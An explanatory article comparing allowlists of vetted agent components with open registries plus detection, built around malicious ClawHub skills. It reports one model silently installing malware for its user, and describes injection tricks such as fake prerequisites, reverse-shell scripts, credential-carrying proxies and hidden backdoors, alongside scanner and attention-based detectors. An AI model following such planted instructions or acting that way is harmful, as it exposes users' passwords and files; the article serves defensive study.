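# Allowlists of vetted AI agent providers versus detection of malicious agents in open ecosystems

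## What agent ecosystems are made of and how something gets admitted

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user, such as running code, browsing the web or buying things. Agents install add-ons that strangers wrote, visit websites and deal with other agents, and each time somebody has to decide what to trust. One approach is an allowlist, which admits vetted providers or products and rejects everything else by default. The opposite approach lets anyone in, then tries to find and remove whatever proves harmful. A third relies on open proof of identity and on limits that apply to every agent, whoever made it. People had much the same argument about app stores and code repositories years ago, but with agents, the item being considered for admission is often a page of plain English.

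OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, and users can extend it with packages called skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. In February 2026, ClawHub carried a malicious skill named "google". Its description covered Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Sheets and Docs, so it matched requests such as help with a budget in Google Sheets. Most of its instructions were ordinary, such as collecting the spreadsheet's ID, a cell range and the data for a job in Sheets. But a "Prerequisites" section near the top contained an instruction to first install openclaw-core, a utility that does not exist. Windows users got a download link, and Mac users got a command to run. *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026), an analysis by the security company Snyk, traced the link to a password-protected archive, which automated scanners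 cannot look inside, and the command to a script on a domain that the attacker controlled.

In Snyk's account, the agent passes the demand on to the user, who pastes the command. Trend Micro, another security company, examined a similar skill with a fake prerequisite and found that the outcome depended on the model inside OpenClaw. Of the two models it described, both now old, GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it, while Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. On a Mac, the malware stole the login password, saved credentials, and files from the desktop, documents and downloads folders, including Excel and CSV files. Hundreds of malicious skills reached ClawHub in the same weeks.

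### Agents, providers and components

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. This includes chat assistants that can run code, and agents that browse the web or write software. A provider is a company or person that supplies an agent or a component for one. A component is anything a third party adds to an agent.

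Agent ecosystems include skills and MCP servers. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills as "organized folders of instructions, scripts, and resources" that an agent loads when it needs them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that also began at Anthropic. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a survey of 98,380 skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by where the code runs. An MCP server's code runs on a machine that somebody else administers, while a skill runs on the user's machine with all the user's privileges.

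That distinction is less clear in practice, because many MCP servers come as packages that the user downloads. Remote servers can also do harm, since whatever a tool returns goes straight into the model's working context. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats a compromised tool as a way both to run malicious code and to insert false instructions. The two kinds of component have also begun to merge. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November that MCP servers can deliver skills along with their tools, in public beta. A company that vets its skills carefully but admits MCP servers without review could now let in unvetted skills through those servers.

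People find components through registries, which are public catalogues or marketplaces. ClawHub accepts uploads. SkillsMP and skills.rest mostly index what their crawlers find in public code repositories, and Liu and colleagues found that neither enforced central vetting. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* lets users install a skill with one command for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, OpenClaw and many other agents. Programmers have used similar registries for software packages for decades and know their risks. In a skill registry, however, "the 'package' is documentation", as the password-manager company 1Password puts it, and people do not expect a readme file to contain an attack.

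### Why a skill is both code and instruction

According to the Agent Skills overview, a skill needs only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions. It can also include folders of scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup, an agent reads only the name and description of each skill it has. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled scripts or opening the other files as the instructions require.

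Each stage gives an attacker a different opening, according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of malicious skills. The name and description can misrepresent the skill or claim permissions it should not have. The instructions can carry prompt injection, text that makes an agent follow an attacker's wishes instead of its user's. The scripts can contain ordinary malicious code. In one example, the script in a skill named math-calculator opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The code does exactly what an earlier malicious Python package did, with a new address filled in. Another example, a google-workspace skill, uses the fake-prerequisite trick, and its dangerous part is a few lines of English.

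Attackers can also split an attack between the instructions and a bundled script. The instructions have the agent prepare something that looks innocent, such as a configuration file, and the script later uses that file to do the damage. Neither part needs to look fully malicious to an inspector who reads it alone.

This is awkward for security tools designed to examine code. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, describes a malicious "Yahoo Finance" skill from ClawHub. No engine flagged it, because the archive contained almost no code and the harm lay in the setup steps. VirusTotal's own AI-based analysis caught the skill by reading the instructions. Legitimate skills also have prerequisites, so whoever checks a skill has to judge whether a request to install something makes sense for the job the skill claims to do.

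### Three places where somebody has to decide

In the spreadsheet case, a component enters an agent. The user usually decides whether to admit it, though an employer, the agent's maker or the registry can decide first. An attacker whose component is admitted gains whatever access the agent already has, which makes more useful agents more valuable targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the result as complete control over the agent's identity, because OpenClaw does not isolate a skill from the agent's own authority. The skill can therefore act through accounts where the agent is logged in.

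Website operators face a different decision when an agent visits. They have to guess from its requests whether it is someone's shopping assistant or a fraudster's script. A malicious agent that gets in can copy content, try stolen passwords and place orders with stolen cards, all at great volume. One obvious way to get in is to pose as a well-known agent, so some services now sign their agents' requests cryptographically. Agents also take a risk with every unfamiliar site they visit, because a page can hide instructions aimed at any agent that reads it.

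Agents also deal with each other, sometimes on behalf of different owners. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an industry body that oversees open standards for agents, hosts the Agent2Agent protocol for this purpose. An attacker can gain a channel to someone else's agent, which has its own data and permissions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious inputs can stay in an agent's memory, pass from one agent to the next and resurface in later decisions. Carelessly admitting one agent may therefore harm people who had no part in the decision to admit it.

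The evidence for deciding what to admit differs a good deal across these settings. Someone installing a skill can read it line by line first. A website operator cannot read a visiting agent and must judge it by its behaviour and whatever identity it presents, as must two agents that meet. Good results in scanning skills therefore do not carry over to websites, and verifying who sent a request by its signature does not show whether a skill is safe.

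### Lists, detectors and the ways a check can fail

An allowlist refuses new items by default until someone approves them, whereas a denylist admits them until someone finds a reason to remove them. The weakness of a denylist is that a flagged item can return as a clone. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Snyk that after the ClawHub marketplace flagged its "google" skill, clones often appeared within hours. Many systems fall between the two. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers steer users towards a directory of vetted tools but let them add their own.

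Detection means finding the harmful items among those that anyone may submit. Every check, automated or manual, has four possible outcomes, and the survey by Liu and colleagues reports numbers for some of them. In January 2026, their automated search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills in the survey. They then ran the flagged skills in a sandbox, manually reviewed those that misbehaved, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

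| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Caught: 157 | False alarm: 4,130 |
| **Passed** | Missed: unknown | Correctly passed: at most 94,093 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of malicious items that the check flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, about 4% here.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious, here 157 out of 4,287, or 3.7%.
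- Prevalence is the share of all items that are malicious, here 0.16%.

The team tested only the skills its search had flagged, so the search's recall can't be calculated and 0.16% is a minimum.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, and the relation is worth writing down:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

A hypothetical detector catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. At the prevalence in the survey, 100,000 skills would include about 160 malicious ones. The detector would catch 152 of them and raise nearly 1,000 false alarms, so only 13% of its warnings would be right. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub in early February 2026, or 12%. At that prevalence, 93% of the same detector's warnings would be right. Buyers can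 therefore learn very little from a vendor's advertised precision unless they know the prevalence behind it.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are depend on when they are counted and how much proof the investigator requires before calling something malicious. Guo and colleagues cite another count from ClawHub, in which Snyk found 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or under 2%.

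Vetting for an allowlist is also a check, with the same four outcomes. A reviewer can mistakenly shut out an honest developer by rejecting a skill, or approve malware that is then listed as trusted.

### What one entry on a list covers

Approval can apply to a provider, a component or an exact version, and these give quite different protection. An entry for a provider admits everything that company publishes, now and in the future. This takes little work to maintain, but anyone who steals the company's publishing account can get malicious releases admitted too. An entry for a component admits a single skill or server along with its future updates. An entry for a version admits one fixed set of files, which the list can identify by a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. With this kind of entry, someone has to approve every update.

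Even the strictest of these admission processes cannot rule out post-approval change, because inspection happens before admission. The Mac command in the "google" skill was hosted on a public text-sharing page, outside the skill. Snyk points out that the attacker could replace the malware at any time without changing the link. A reviewer could therefore have approved the exact files, verified by hash, and the skill could still have turned harmful the next day. A remote MCP server poses the same problem more directly, since its operator can change the program without changing the address.

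### How large the registries are

Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (22 October 2026) reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. By then, ten months after Anthropic made the skill format an open standard, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. On the same day, Anthropic donated the format's name, logo, code repositories and web domain to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, and anyone may use it without joining the foundation.

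The shared format lets any author, including a malicious one, write a skill once and have it work on dozens of agents. Each registry and platform still decides who may publish. At the time of the transfer, security guidance for people who write and install skills was still an item on a proposed roadmap.

The registries grew fast over the year. Liu and colleagues collected 73,193 skills from SkillsMP in January 2026. By June, Guo and colleagues counted more than 1.6 million on SkillsMP and more than 64,000 on ClawHub. The June figure for SkillsMP alone exceeds Anthropic's October total for all published skills, so the two were clearly counted differently. Counts of MCP servers also differ. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party tracker, showed 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official MCP registry, while the directory MCP Servers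 advertises about 9,800. Traffic has grown even faster than the catalogues. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August.

Most of those listings get little measured use. AgentMarketIndex counted 99 million package downloads over 30 days, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of them. Downloads are a rough guide to use, and about two-thirds of the listings have no measurable count. A very short allowlist could still cover most of the measured downloads from that catalogue, but it would exclude tens of thousands of other entries.

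## The case for admitting only vetted providers

The argument for allowlists is older than AI agents and comes from people who ran firewalls and antivirus software. The firewall designer Marcus Ranum makes it bluntly in his essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The first idea on his list is "default permit", or letting everything through except what someone has chosen to block. The second is "enumerating badness", or keeping a list of everything harmful. A denylist does both. Early network managers, for example, blocked three services for remote login and file transfer and let all other traffic in. Whenever someone found a weakness in another service, the managers had to block that service before attackers used it. Ranum regards this kind of arms race as a clear symptom of default permit.

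Much of Ranum's case rests on how many programs each approach has to track. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts estimated that between 200 and 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his own computer. He argued that tracking those 30 and blocking everything else would be far less work, and would also stop viruses that nobody had seen before. He had used the same approach to protect an online-banking site. Its load balancer, the machine that distributes incoming traffic, passed on only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses and sent everything else to a locked-down server with nothing of value on it. By his account, the site held up well.

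Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. There is no limit to the number of harmful components, and attackers can change them whenever a defence catches one.
2. Any one user or company needs only a few components and can say which.
3. A list of needed components is therefore shorter than a list of harmful ones, and easier to keep up to date.
4. A component missing from an allowlist costs somebody a delay. A component missing from a denylist can cost them their passwords.
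5. It is therefore better to list what people need and refuse the rest.

This argument leaves out the work of vetting. In Ranum's example, he already trusted his 30 programs, so he only had to list them. Someone who needs a skill for Google Sheets still has to find out whether a particular one is safe.

### What changes when the software is an agent

Admitting a bad provider can do more harm when agents can act as well as read data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools on public MCP servers by whether they read data, reason about it or change something. Tools that change something, such as those that edit files or send emails, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These shares are estimated from downloads, not from how often agents called the tools. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or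 a whole computer.

Approving one skill can also admit a lot of other software. A skill can declare dependencies from several package managers at once (*skills registry threat models*, 2026). Installing it then runs install commands on the user's machine for packages the user never chose.

A malicious component can do its harm before anyone investigates it. The fake "google" skill could steal a user's passwords in one successful run, and removing it from ClawHub afterwards did not undo the theft. Stein makes the same point about tools that transfer cryptocurrency, where the loss can be immediate and irreversible. Detection after release always leaves some early users exposed, whereas an allowlist blocks unknown components without relying on those users to discover the problem.

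A technical limit also suggests that people need few components. An agent keeps the description of every installed skill in its prompt, and each description takes up 50 to 280 tokens on every message. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *@skills* that an agent can choose reliably among fewer than a hundred skills, while their July crawl found 56,804 published ones. Most of the team works at a company whose product avoids this limit by letting users call any skill by name without installing it. The limit therefore applies only to skills that an agent picks for itself, and someone who calls skills by name could use many more.

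The assumption that needs are few and known is much weaker across a whole population of users. Millions of people can use the same word processor, but skills often describe how to do a particular job, and jobs differ from user to user. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found that nearly half of 123,319 English-language skills on skills.sh, a large public directory, had at least ten downloads a week (58,311 skills). A list that admitted only the most popular skills could also leave out healthcare entirely. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026), the most popular healthcare skill had 230 installs, compared with 6,100 for the most popular skill of any kind on OpenClaw.

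When executives objected that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every application, Ranum asked how they could run a technology department without knowing what the technology was doing. That is a fair reply to a company, which employs people to know what its technology does, but it does not help a home user, who may not know what a skill does until after trying it.

### How a component gets onto a list and off it again

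Full vetting has six steps: an identity check, a review, a signature, pinning to an exact version, re-review of updates, and revocation. The directories run by OpenAI and Anthropic cover some of these steps much more thoroughly than others. OpenAI's directory, which serves ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, lists plugins. A plugin can contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. The directory now includes what OpenAI used to call ChatGPT apps. Anthropic's directory lists MCP servers that work with Claude, which Anthropic calls connectors.

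OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify their identity as an individual or a business. They must also prove that they control their server's domain by placing a token from OpenAI at a set web address. Anthropic asks for a company name, website and contact, and anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit. Its policy says that developers must own or control the addresses their software connects to, but Anthropic does not require proof of domain ownership. An identity check makes impersonation harder and gives the directory someone to contact if there is a problem, but it doesn't show what the publisher intends.

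To review a plugin, OpenAI automatically scans its description, skills and tools. For a plugin with an MCP server, the developer also supplies a video, a test account if users have to sign in, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should decline. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists common reasons for rejection, including wrong results, undisclosed collection of personal data, and tools labelled "read-only" that change something.

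Anthropic also starts with an automatic scan. By default, a connector that passes goes into the directory with the label "Community". If a connector looks especially useful, Anthropic may then select it for a slower "Verified" review, in which Anthropic's reviewers run a functional test of every tool.

Some rules exist to make review possible. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid general-purpose tools that can carry out operations the developer has not listed separately, because reviewers would never see those operations. Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, and its Software Directory Policy bans hidden or encoded instructions and instructions that an agent fetches from elsewhere. Both companies exclude tools that transfer money, which limits the damage if a reviewer makes a mistake.

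Neither process guarantees security. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit", although an earlier version of its *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". Functional tests show that a tool works as described when a reviewer uses it. At OpenAI, the reviewer signs in with an account that the developer provided, so a dishonest developer could program the server to detect that account and hide harmful behaviour during the review.

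A publisher can sign a package with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files came from that publisher and that nobody has altered them since. With a remote MCP server, the user has no files to check and must rely on the server's web address to identify the publisher, though neither a signature nor an address shows that the package or server is safe. OpenAI ties each plugin to one server address, and a developer who wants to move to a different host must submit a new plugin for review.

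**Pinning** a file means approving one exact hash. ClawHub's command-line tool partly supports this, according to its documentation on skills.sh. The tool can install a chosen version and uses hashes to identify which version a user has, but its update command installs the latest version unless the user specifies another.

Yin and colleagues object to pinning altogether. A skill that explains how to use an online service goes out of date when the service changes, and they think freezing the text gives only an appearance of safety. That is a good reason to update pinned skills promptly, but pinning still protects users if someone hijacks the publisher's account.

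**Re-review.** OpenAI can lock only part of a remote server to the reviewed version. It stores each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and after publication it checks the server daily for changes. New tools stay hidden from users until they pass automated checks, and ChatGPT keeps using a tool's old description until a rewritten one passes. But OpenAI does not keep a copy of the server's code, and changes to that code take effect immediately.

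Listed connectors change often. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors across the two directories for about six weeks in 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, and 21 connectors that could only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes. Most of the changes were probably ordinary product development, but a connector that a company approved in May could still have quite different powers by July.

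Both companies can remove a listing at any time and for any reason. Under its directory terms, Anthropic has no obligation to monitor what it lists, so removal may depend on somebody reporting a problem. Removal also doesn't stop users who know a connector's address from adding it to Claude themselves. Anthropic's directory is therefore closer to a set of labelled recommendations than to an allowlist that blocks everything else.

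### Company-wide allowlists

Employers can enforce such recommendations. In August, GitHub announced in *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) that companies could control which MCP servers run in its Copilot coding assistant. An administrator lists the permitted servers in a central file, and the restriction applies in the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line tool and VS Code. Copilot blocks any server whose entry is malformed or cannot be verified.

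The allowlist's security depends on how the file identifies servers. An administrator can specify the web address of a remote server or the exact command that starts a local one. The file also accepts names, but GitHub warns that these offer no security because a user can give any server an approved name. A company can instead host its own registry of approved servers, but this method identifies them only by name or ID. Users can bypass it by editing a configuration file, according to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*.

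Even an allowlist that matches exact commands leaves some room for evasion. Anthropic's similar controls for Claude Code, its coding agent, compare every part of the command in order but don't compare environment variables. A program reads these settings as it starts, and they can change the code it loads. Anthropic therefore suggests that administrators who want to control them define the server in a managed file, which can also prevent employees from adding their own servers.

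These controls enforce a decision that the company has to make for itself. Anthropic says it does not audit the security of any MCP server, and GitHub leaves the choice of servers to its customers. Cline, which makes another coding agent, advises companies to read a server's source code, examine its permissions and data access, and check that someone maintains it. Providers of commercial remote servers often do not publish the source code, and even when they do, a customer cannot easily confirm that the server is running the same code.

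A company's own allowlist is still the closest match to what Ranum had in mind. The company knows what work its employees do, and a few dozen servers may cover most of it. An administrator can block everything else, so employees don't each have to judge the risk.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

One objection to vetting is that careful review takes too many people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a directory receives 500 submissions a day and each takes two hours to review. That is 1,000 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 125 reviewers working eight hours each. If submissions arrive seven days a week but reviewers work five, the directory needs 175 reviewers.

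Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, counted an average of 1,918 new skills a day on skills.sh, an open directory, between 16 January and 5 February 2026, with a peak of 8,857 in one day. If each skill took two hours to review, an average day's submissions would occupy about 480 reviewers working eight hours each. A vetted directory would probably receive fewer submissions, because an entry requirement would deter some people.

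Updates add to the work. Reviewing each of the 931 connectors that changed during PromptArmor's six-week study only once, for two hours each, would have occupied about eight people for the whole period. One developer has already reported waiting almost two months for approval of a small fix, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*.

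Anthropic reserves human review for the connectors that seem most useful. This keeps the workload manageable, but leaves an automatic scan as the main safeguard for many of the others. In practice, the Community tier relies on detecting malicious connectors before listing them.

An allowlist needs to cover only what people use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) left unused skills out of its security study because "a skill nobody installs exposes nobody". Many other entries would not need a full review because they are unusable or duplicate another entry. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 8,656 of 17,630 entries in MCP markets were valid, with the rest abandoned, empty or otherwise unusable. Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of skills shared a name with at least one other, although a shared name does not prove that two skills do the same thing.

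The evidence on concentration is strongest for MCP servers, where a handful of listings account for most of the measured downloads. Skills are harder to assess. Ling and colleagues' category averages imply that web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings but about 12% of installs. Some kinds of skill are therefore far more popular than others, but the averages don't show how many individual skills an allowlist would need. Download counts can also mislead. One of ClawHub's most popular skills had 158,231 downloads but only 3,445 installs, according to gonzoml's *I read 47,094 ClawHub skills so your agent doesn’t have to*.

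Covering most installs is also easier than covering everything each person needs. Suppose a list includes the components behind 95% of installs, and a user needs ten components, each with an independent 95% chance of being listed. The chance that all ten are listed is only about 60%, and for someone who needs twenty, it falls to about 36%. People in specialised fields would do worse, since more of what they need lies outside the popular categories.

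A workable allowlist therefore needs a quick way to ask for additions. On Claude's Team plan, for example, an employee who cannot enable a connector sees a "Request" button that sends the question to the account's owners. Reviewers then spend their time on components that somebody has asked for, and a missing entry delays the employee for as long as it takes to get an answer.

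## The case for open entry with detection

A request button helps only with components that somebody knows about. A new skill by an unknown author has no users to request it, and under an allowlist it can't gain any until a reviewer approves it. The alternative is to let anyone publish, have software check every submission, and rely on outsiders to find what the software misses.

### Newcomers that no gatekeeper expected

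The best-known argument for open entry predates AI agents. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008) calls the internet and the personal computer "generative", meaning they can produce "unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences". Anyone could write a program for them and share it without asking permission. Commercial online services such as CompuServe and Prodigy wanted to approve whatever appeared on their networks. They offered more than the internet at first, but in Zittrain's account this slowed them down, and the internet overtook them.

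Many of Zittrain's examples are outsiders. Peter Tattam, an amateur programmer in Tasmania, gave Windows internet support before Microsoft did, and because copies cost almost nothing, millions of people could use it. eBay moved auctions online before Christie's or Sotheby's did. The telephone company AT&T kept other firms' devices off its network until the law forced it to admit them. Outsiders then introduced answering machines and the modem, which let computers exchange data over a network meant for conversation.

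Established companies often overlook such ideas even when they could profit from them. Zittrain cites the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that leading hard disk makers quickly adopted technology that improved their existing products but fell behind on simpler products that appealed at first only to small new markets. They had the engineers to make these products, but their managers focused on the largest customers. Someone compiling a vetted list could make a similar mistake by starting with whatever looks most useful to existing users.

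Skills have most of the features that Zittrain thinks make a technology generative. People can write one in plain English, the format is free to use, and other users can install it with a single command. OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger created, is itself a newcomer. By February 2026, VirusTotal was calling it the fastest-growing ecosystem for personal AI agents, in the same post that reported hundreds of malicious skills.

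Zittrain's history shows that unknown outsiders can make important contributions, but because it is a collection of successes, it cannot show how much harm open entry also allowed. A quick, cheap review might have approved Tattam's software too, so the argument for open entry is strongest against vetting that is slow, expensive or hard to predict.

Zittrain accepts that openness can undermine itself, because people who have run harmful code become wary of all new code and ask for machines that restrict what they can install. One remedy is for users to pool what they know. Zittrain describes Herdict, a program from a project by Harvard's Berkman Center and the Oxford Internet Institute. It was meant to show people about to run new software how many other machines ran it, how popular it was among self-described experts, how long it had been around, and whether it seemed to cause crashes or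 pop-up advertisements.

This kind of detection needs somebody to run the software first. Zittrain thinks experiments thrive when people can learn from failure without catastrophe. He suggests splitting a computer into a "Green" part for important data and a "Red" part for experiments, with a button to reset it. One drawback he sees is that people want their programs to share documents. For example, a skill that manages email is useless without access to the email.

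### Cheap checks and outside inspectors

Automated checks answer the objection that careful review takes too many people. A skill is mostly text, which a language model can read cheaply. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills with a detector called Locate-and-Judge, and the language model that made the judgements cost about $34. At that rate, judging an average day's new skills on skills.sh would cost about 50 cents, while reviewing them by hand would occupy about 480 people. People still have to examine the skills that the scan flags, but there are far fewer of those.

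An open registry also lets outsiders inspect everything on it. Etteib and colleagues collected the skills they studied through the marketplaces' public interfaces, told the marketplaces about every skill they confirmed as malicious, and released their labelled examples for other researchers. Several security companies have searched ClawHub in a similar way. The operators of an open registry therefore get free help from people with different tools and different ideas about where to look.

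Outside inspection is possible without open entry, since PromptArmor could track connectors in two vetted directories. But outsiders can see only the tools a remote connector offers, not its code.

### How ClawHub came to scan its skills

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, with no other restriction, according to The Hacker News. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov then carried out the audit that found 341 malicious skills (Koi, 2026), working with an OpenClaw agent named Alex that had itself been installing ClawHub skills. Yomtov checked every finding.

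All but six of these skills belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. It relied on fake prerequisites and included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 skills for Google Workspace. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's command-line tool.

On 2 February, VirusTotal reported that one account, "hightower6eu", had published 314 skills, all malicious. VirusTotal's hashes for the Windows and Mac malware match Koi's, so most of ClawHavoc probably came from that account. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish would have made the campaign much more laborious, without requiring anyone to review the skills.

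ClawHub's first response was a reporting button. Signed-in users could each have up to 20 active reports, and the marketplace automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. Reporting helps only after somebody notices a problem, and four hostile accounts could use it to hide a legitimate skill.

Automatic scanning followed later that month, as The Hacker News reported. OpenClaw and VirusTotal described the process in their joint announcement:

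1. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP archive, using the same compression settings and timestamps every time. It adds a file with information about the publisher and earlier versions.
2. It computes a hash of the whole archive.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed the same archive, ClawHub uses that result.
4. Otherwise, it uploads the archive for a new scan.
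5. Code Insight, VirusTotal's tool based on Google's Gemini models, reads SKILL.md and any scripts or other files it refers to. It then summarises what the skill does, such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data.
6. ClawHub approves a skill that Code Insight considers benign, puts a warning on a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
7. It scans every active skill again each day.

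Skills must be packed the same way each time, because a different timestamp would change the hash even if the skill stayed the same. But the archive also contains the publisher's details, so an exact copy from another account gets a new hash. The lookup therefore avoids repeating work on the same archive, but the new scan has to catch clones.

The announcement calls the scanning "not a silver bullet", because malicious instructions in ordinary language do not trigger a virus signature and a carefully written prompt injection will not be in a database of known threats. Code Insight can catch some of these by reading the skill, but users still get the warning that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". The developers also expected false alarms and gave publishers an email address for appeals. Suspicious skills stayed available, so users had to decide what to do about the warning.

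By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen from 341 to 824, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen from 12% to just under 8%. Some of the newly counted malicious skills posed as security scanners. Koi's total doesn't separate skills that arrived after scanning began from those already there, so it can't be used to measure how much the scanning helped.

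### What each kind of detector needs to see

ClawHub's pipeline combines two kinds of detector, and other systems use two more.

| Detector | What it examines | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signatures | Files | An earlier sighting of the malware | New malware and harmful instructions |
| Fixed rules | Text and code | A pattern that someone wrote in advance | The same command in another form |
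| Language model | Instructions and code together | Enough text to compare the skill's purpose with its demands | Harm inside a long, ordinary document |
| Sandbox | Behaviour during a test run | An isolated machine and a task that triggers the harm | Harm that does not occur during the test |

A signature can be the hash of a malicious file or a distinctive piece of its code. Detection therefore depends heavily on which file the scanner sees. Every antivirus engine passed the "Yahoo Finance" skill, but several of the same engines flagged the Windows program that it told users to download, and 16 flagged the Mac program. The Windows program was in a password-protected archive, but anyone who read the skill's instructions had the password.

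Fixed rules flag suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. ClawHavoc's Mac command was a good target for such a rule because it decoded a string of encoded text and passed the result straight to the command line. Rules take little compute, and a reviewer can easily see why one was triggered. But some legitimate installers also download and run scripts, so a broad rule flags them too, while attackers can easily avoid a narrow one.

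A language model can judge whether a request makes sense for the job, as Code Insight did with the "Yahoo Finance" skill. Etteib and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a stock-analysis skill sent every request through a proxy, or intermediate server. The skill's text contained the proxy's address and password. Whoever ran the proxy could read the user's queries and alter the answers. The attack required one line of configuration and no suspicious commands.

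A sandbox is an isolated computer on which a tester can run a skill and record the files it opens and the servers it contacts. Two of the skills in Koi's audit, better-polymarket and polymarket-all-in-one, contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor around line 180 that ran during a search. A sandbox would have recorded the connection to the attacker's server, but only if the tester had run a search, not just installed the skill. Test runs also take more time and computing power than reading the skill.

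By June 2026, ClawHub was combining several detectors and checking skills before publication. Its new system, ClawScan, gives an AI agent the results from VirusTotal, fixed rules, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines rules with a language model. The agent also considers the skill's origin and moderation history, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw expected the three scanners to agree on most skills, but they rarely did. Of 67,453 skills, only 468 were flagged by all three scanners, and nearly 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one.

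The scanners checked for different things. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills because it checks for hidden instructions, excessive powers and other risks that harmless skills can also have. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. ClawScan had both scanners' results as input, so these counts don't independently test either one. ClawScan also labelled 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, suspicious. Warnings on that many skills give users little help in choosing.

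### Locate-and-Judge, step by step

Locate-and-Judge is meant to find the few lines in a skill that a language model should examine closely. Many existing defences against prompt injection assume that an agent's instructions come from one place and untrusted data from another, so an instruction inside the data is a warning sign. That sign doesn't work for skills, which consist entirely of instructions. When Etteib and colleagues tried Attention Tracker, an older detector that relies on this separation, it scored 0.564, where guessing would score 0.5.

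The method first splits the skill into spans, such as headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then reads the whole skill. Its prompt tells it to act as a coding agent loading the skill and to understand the behavior the skill is meant to produce. The prompt does not tell it to judge whether anything is malicious.

The useful output is the model's attention. As a language model processes each token, which is a word or part of a word, it gives the earlier tokens weights that determine how much each one influences the result. The team's hypothesis is that an injected instruction has to attract attention, since otherwise the model would not follow it. The model calculates these weights many times over, in successive layers that each contain several "heads". Locate-and-Judge looks at the part of the prompt that comes after the skill and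 measures how much attention it pays to each token in the skill:

token score = average attention the token receives, over the last four layers, all heads and all prompt tokens after the skill

span score = sum of the scores of the span's tokens

The span score is a sum, so it favours long spans over short ones. The team used this version for its marketplace scan because it is quick to compute on long skills. For the laboratory results, the team used a variant that standardises the weights before summing them.

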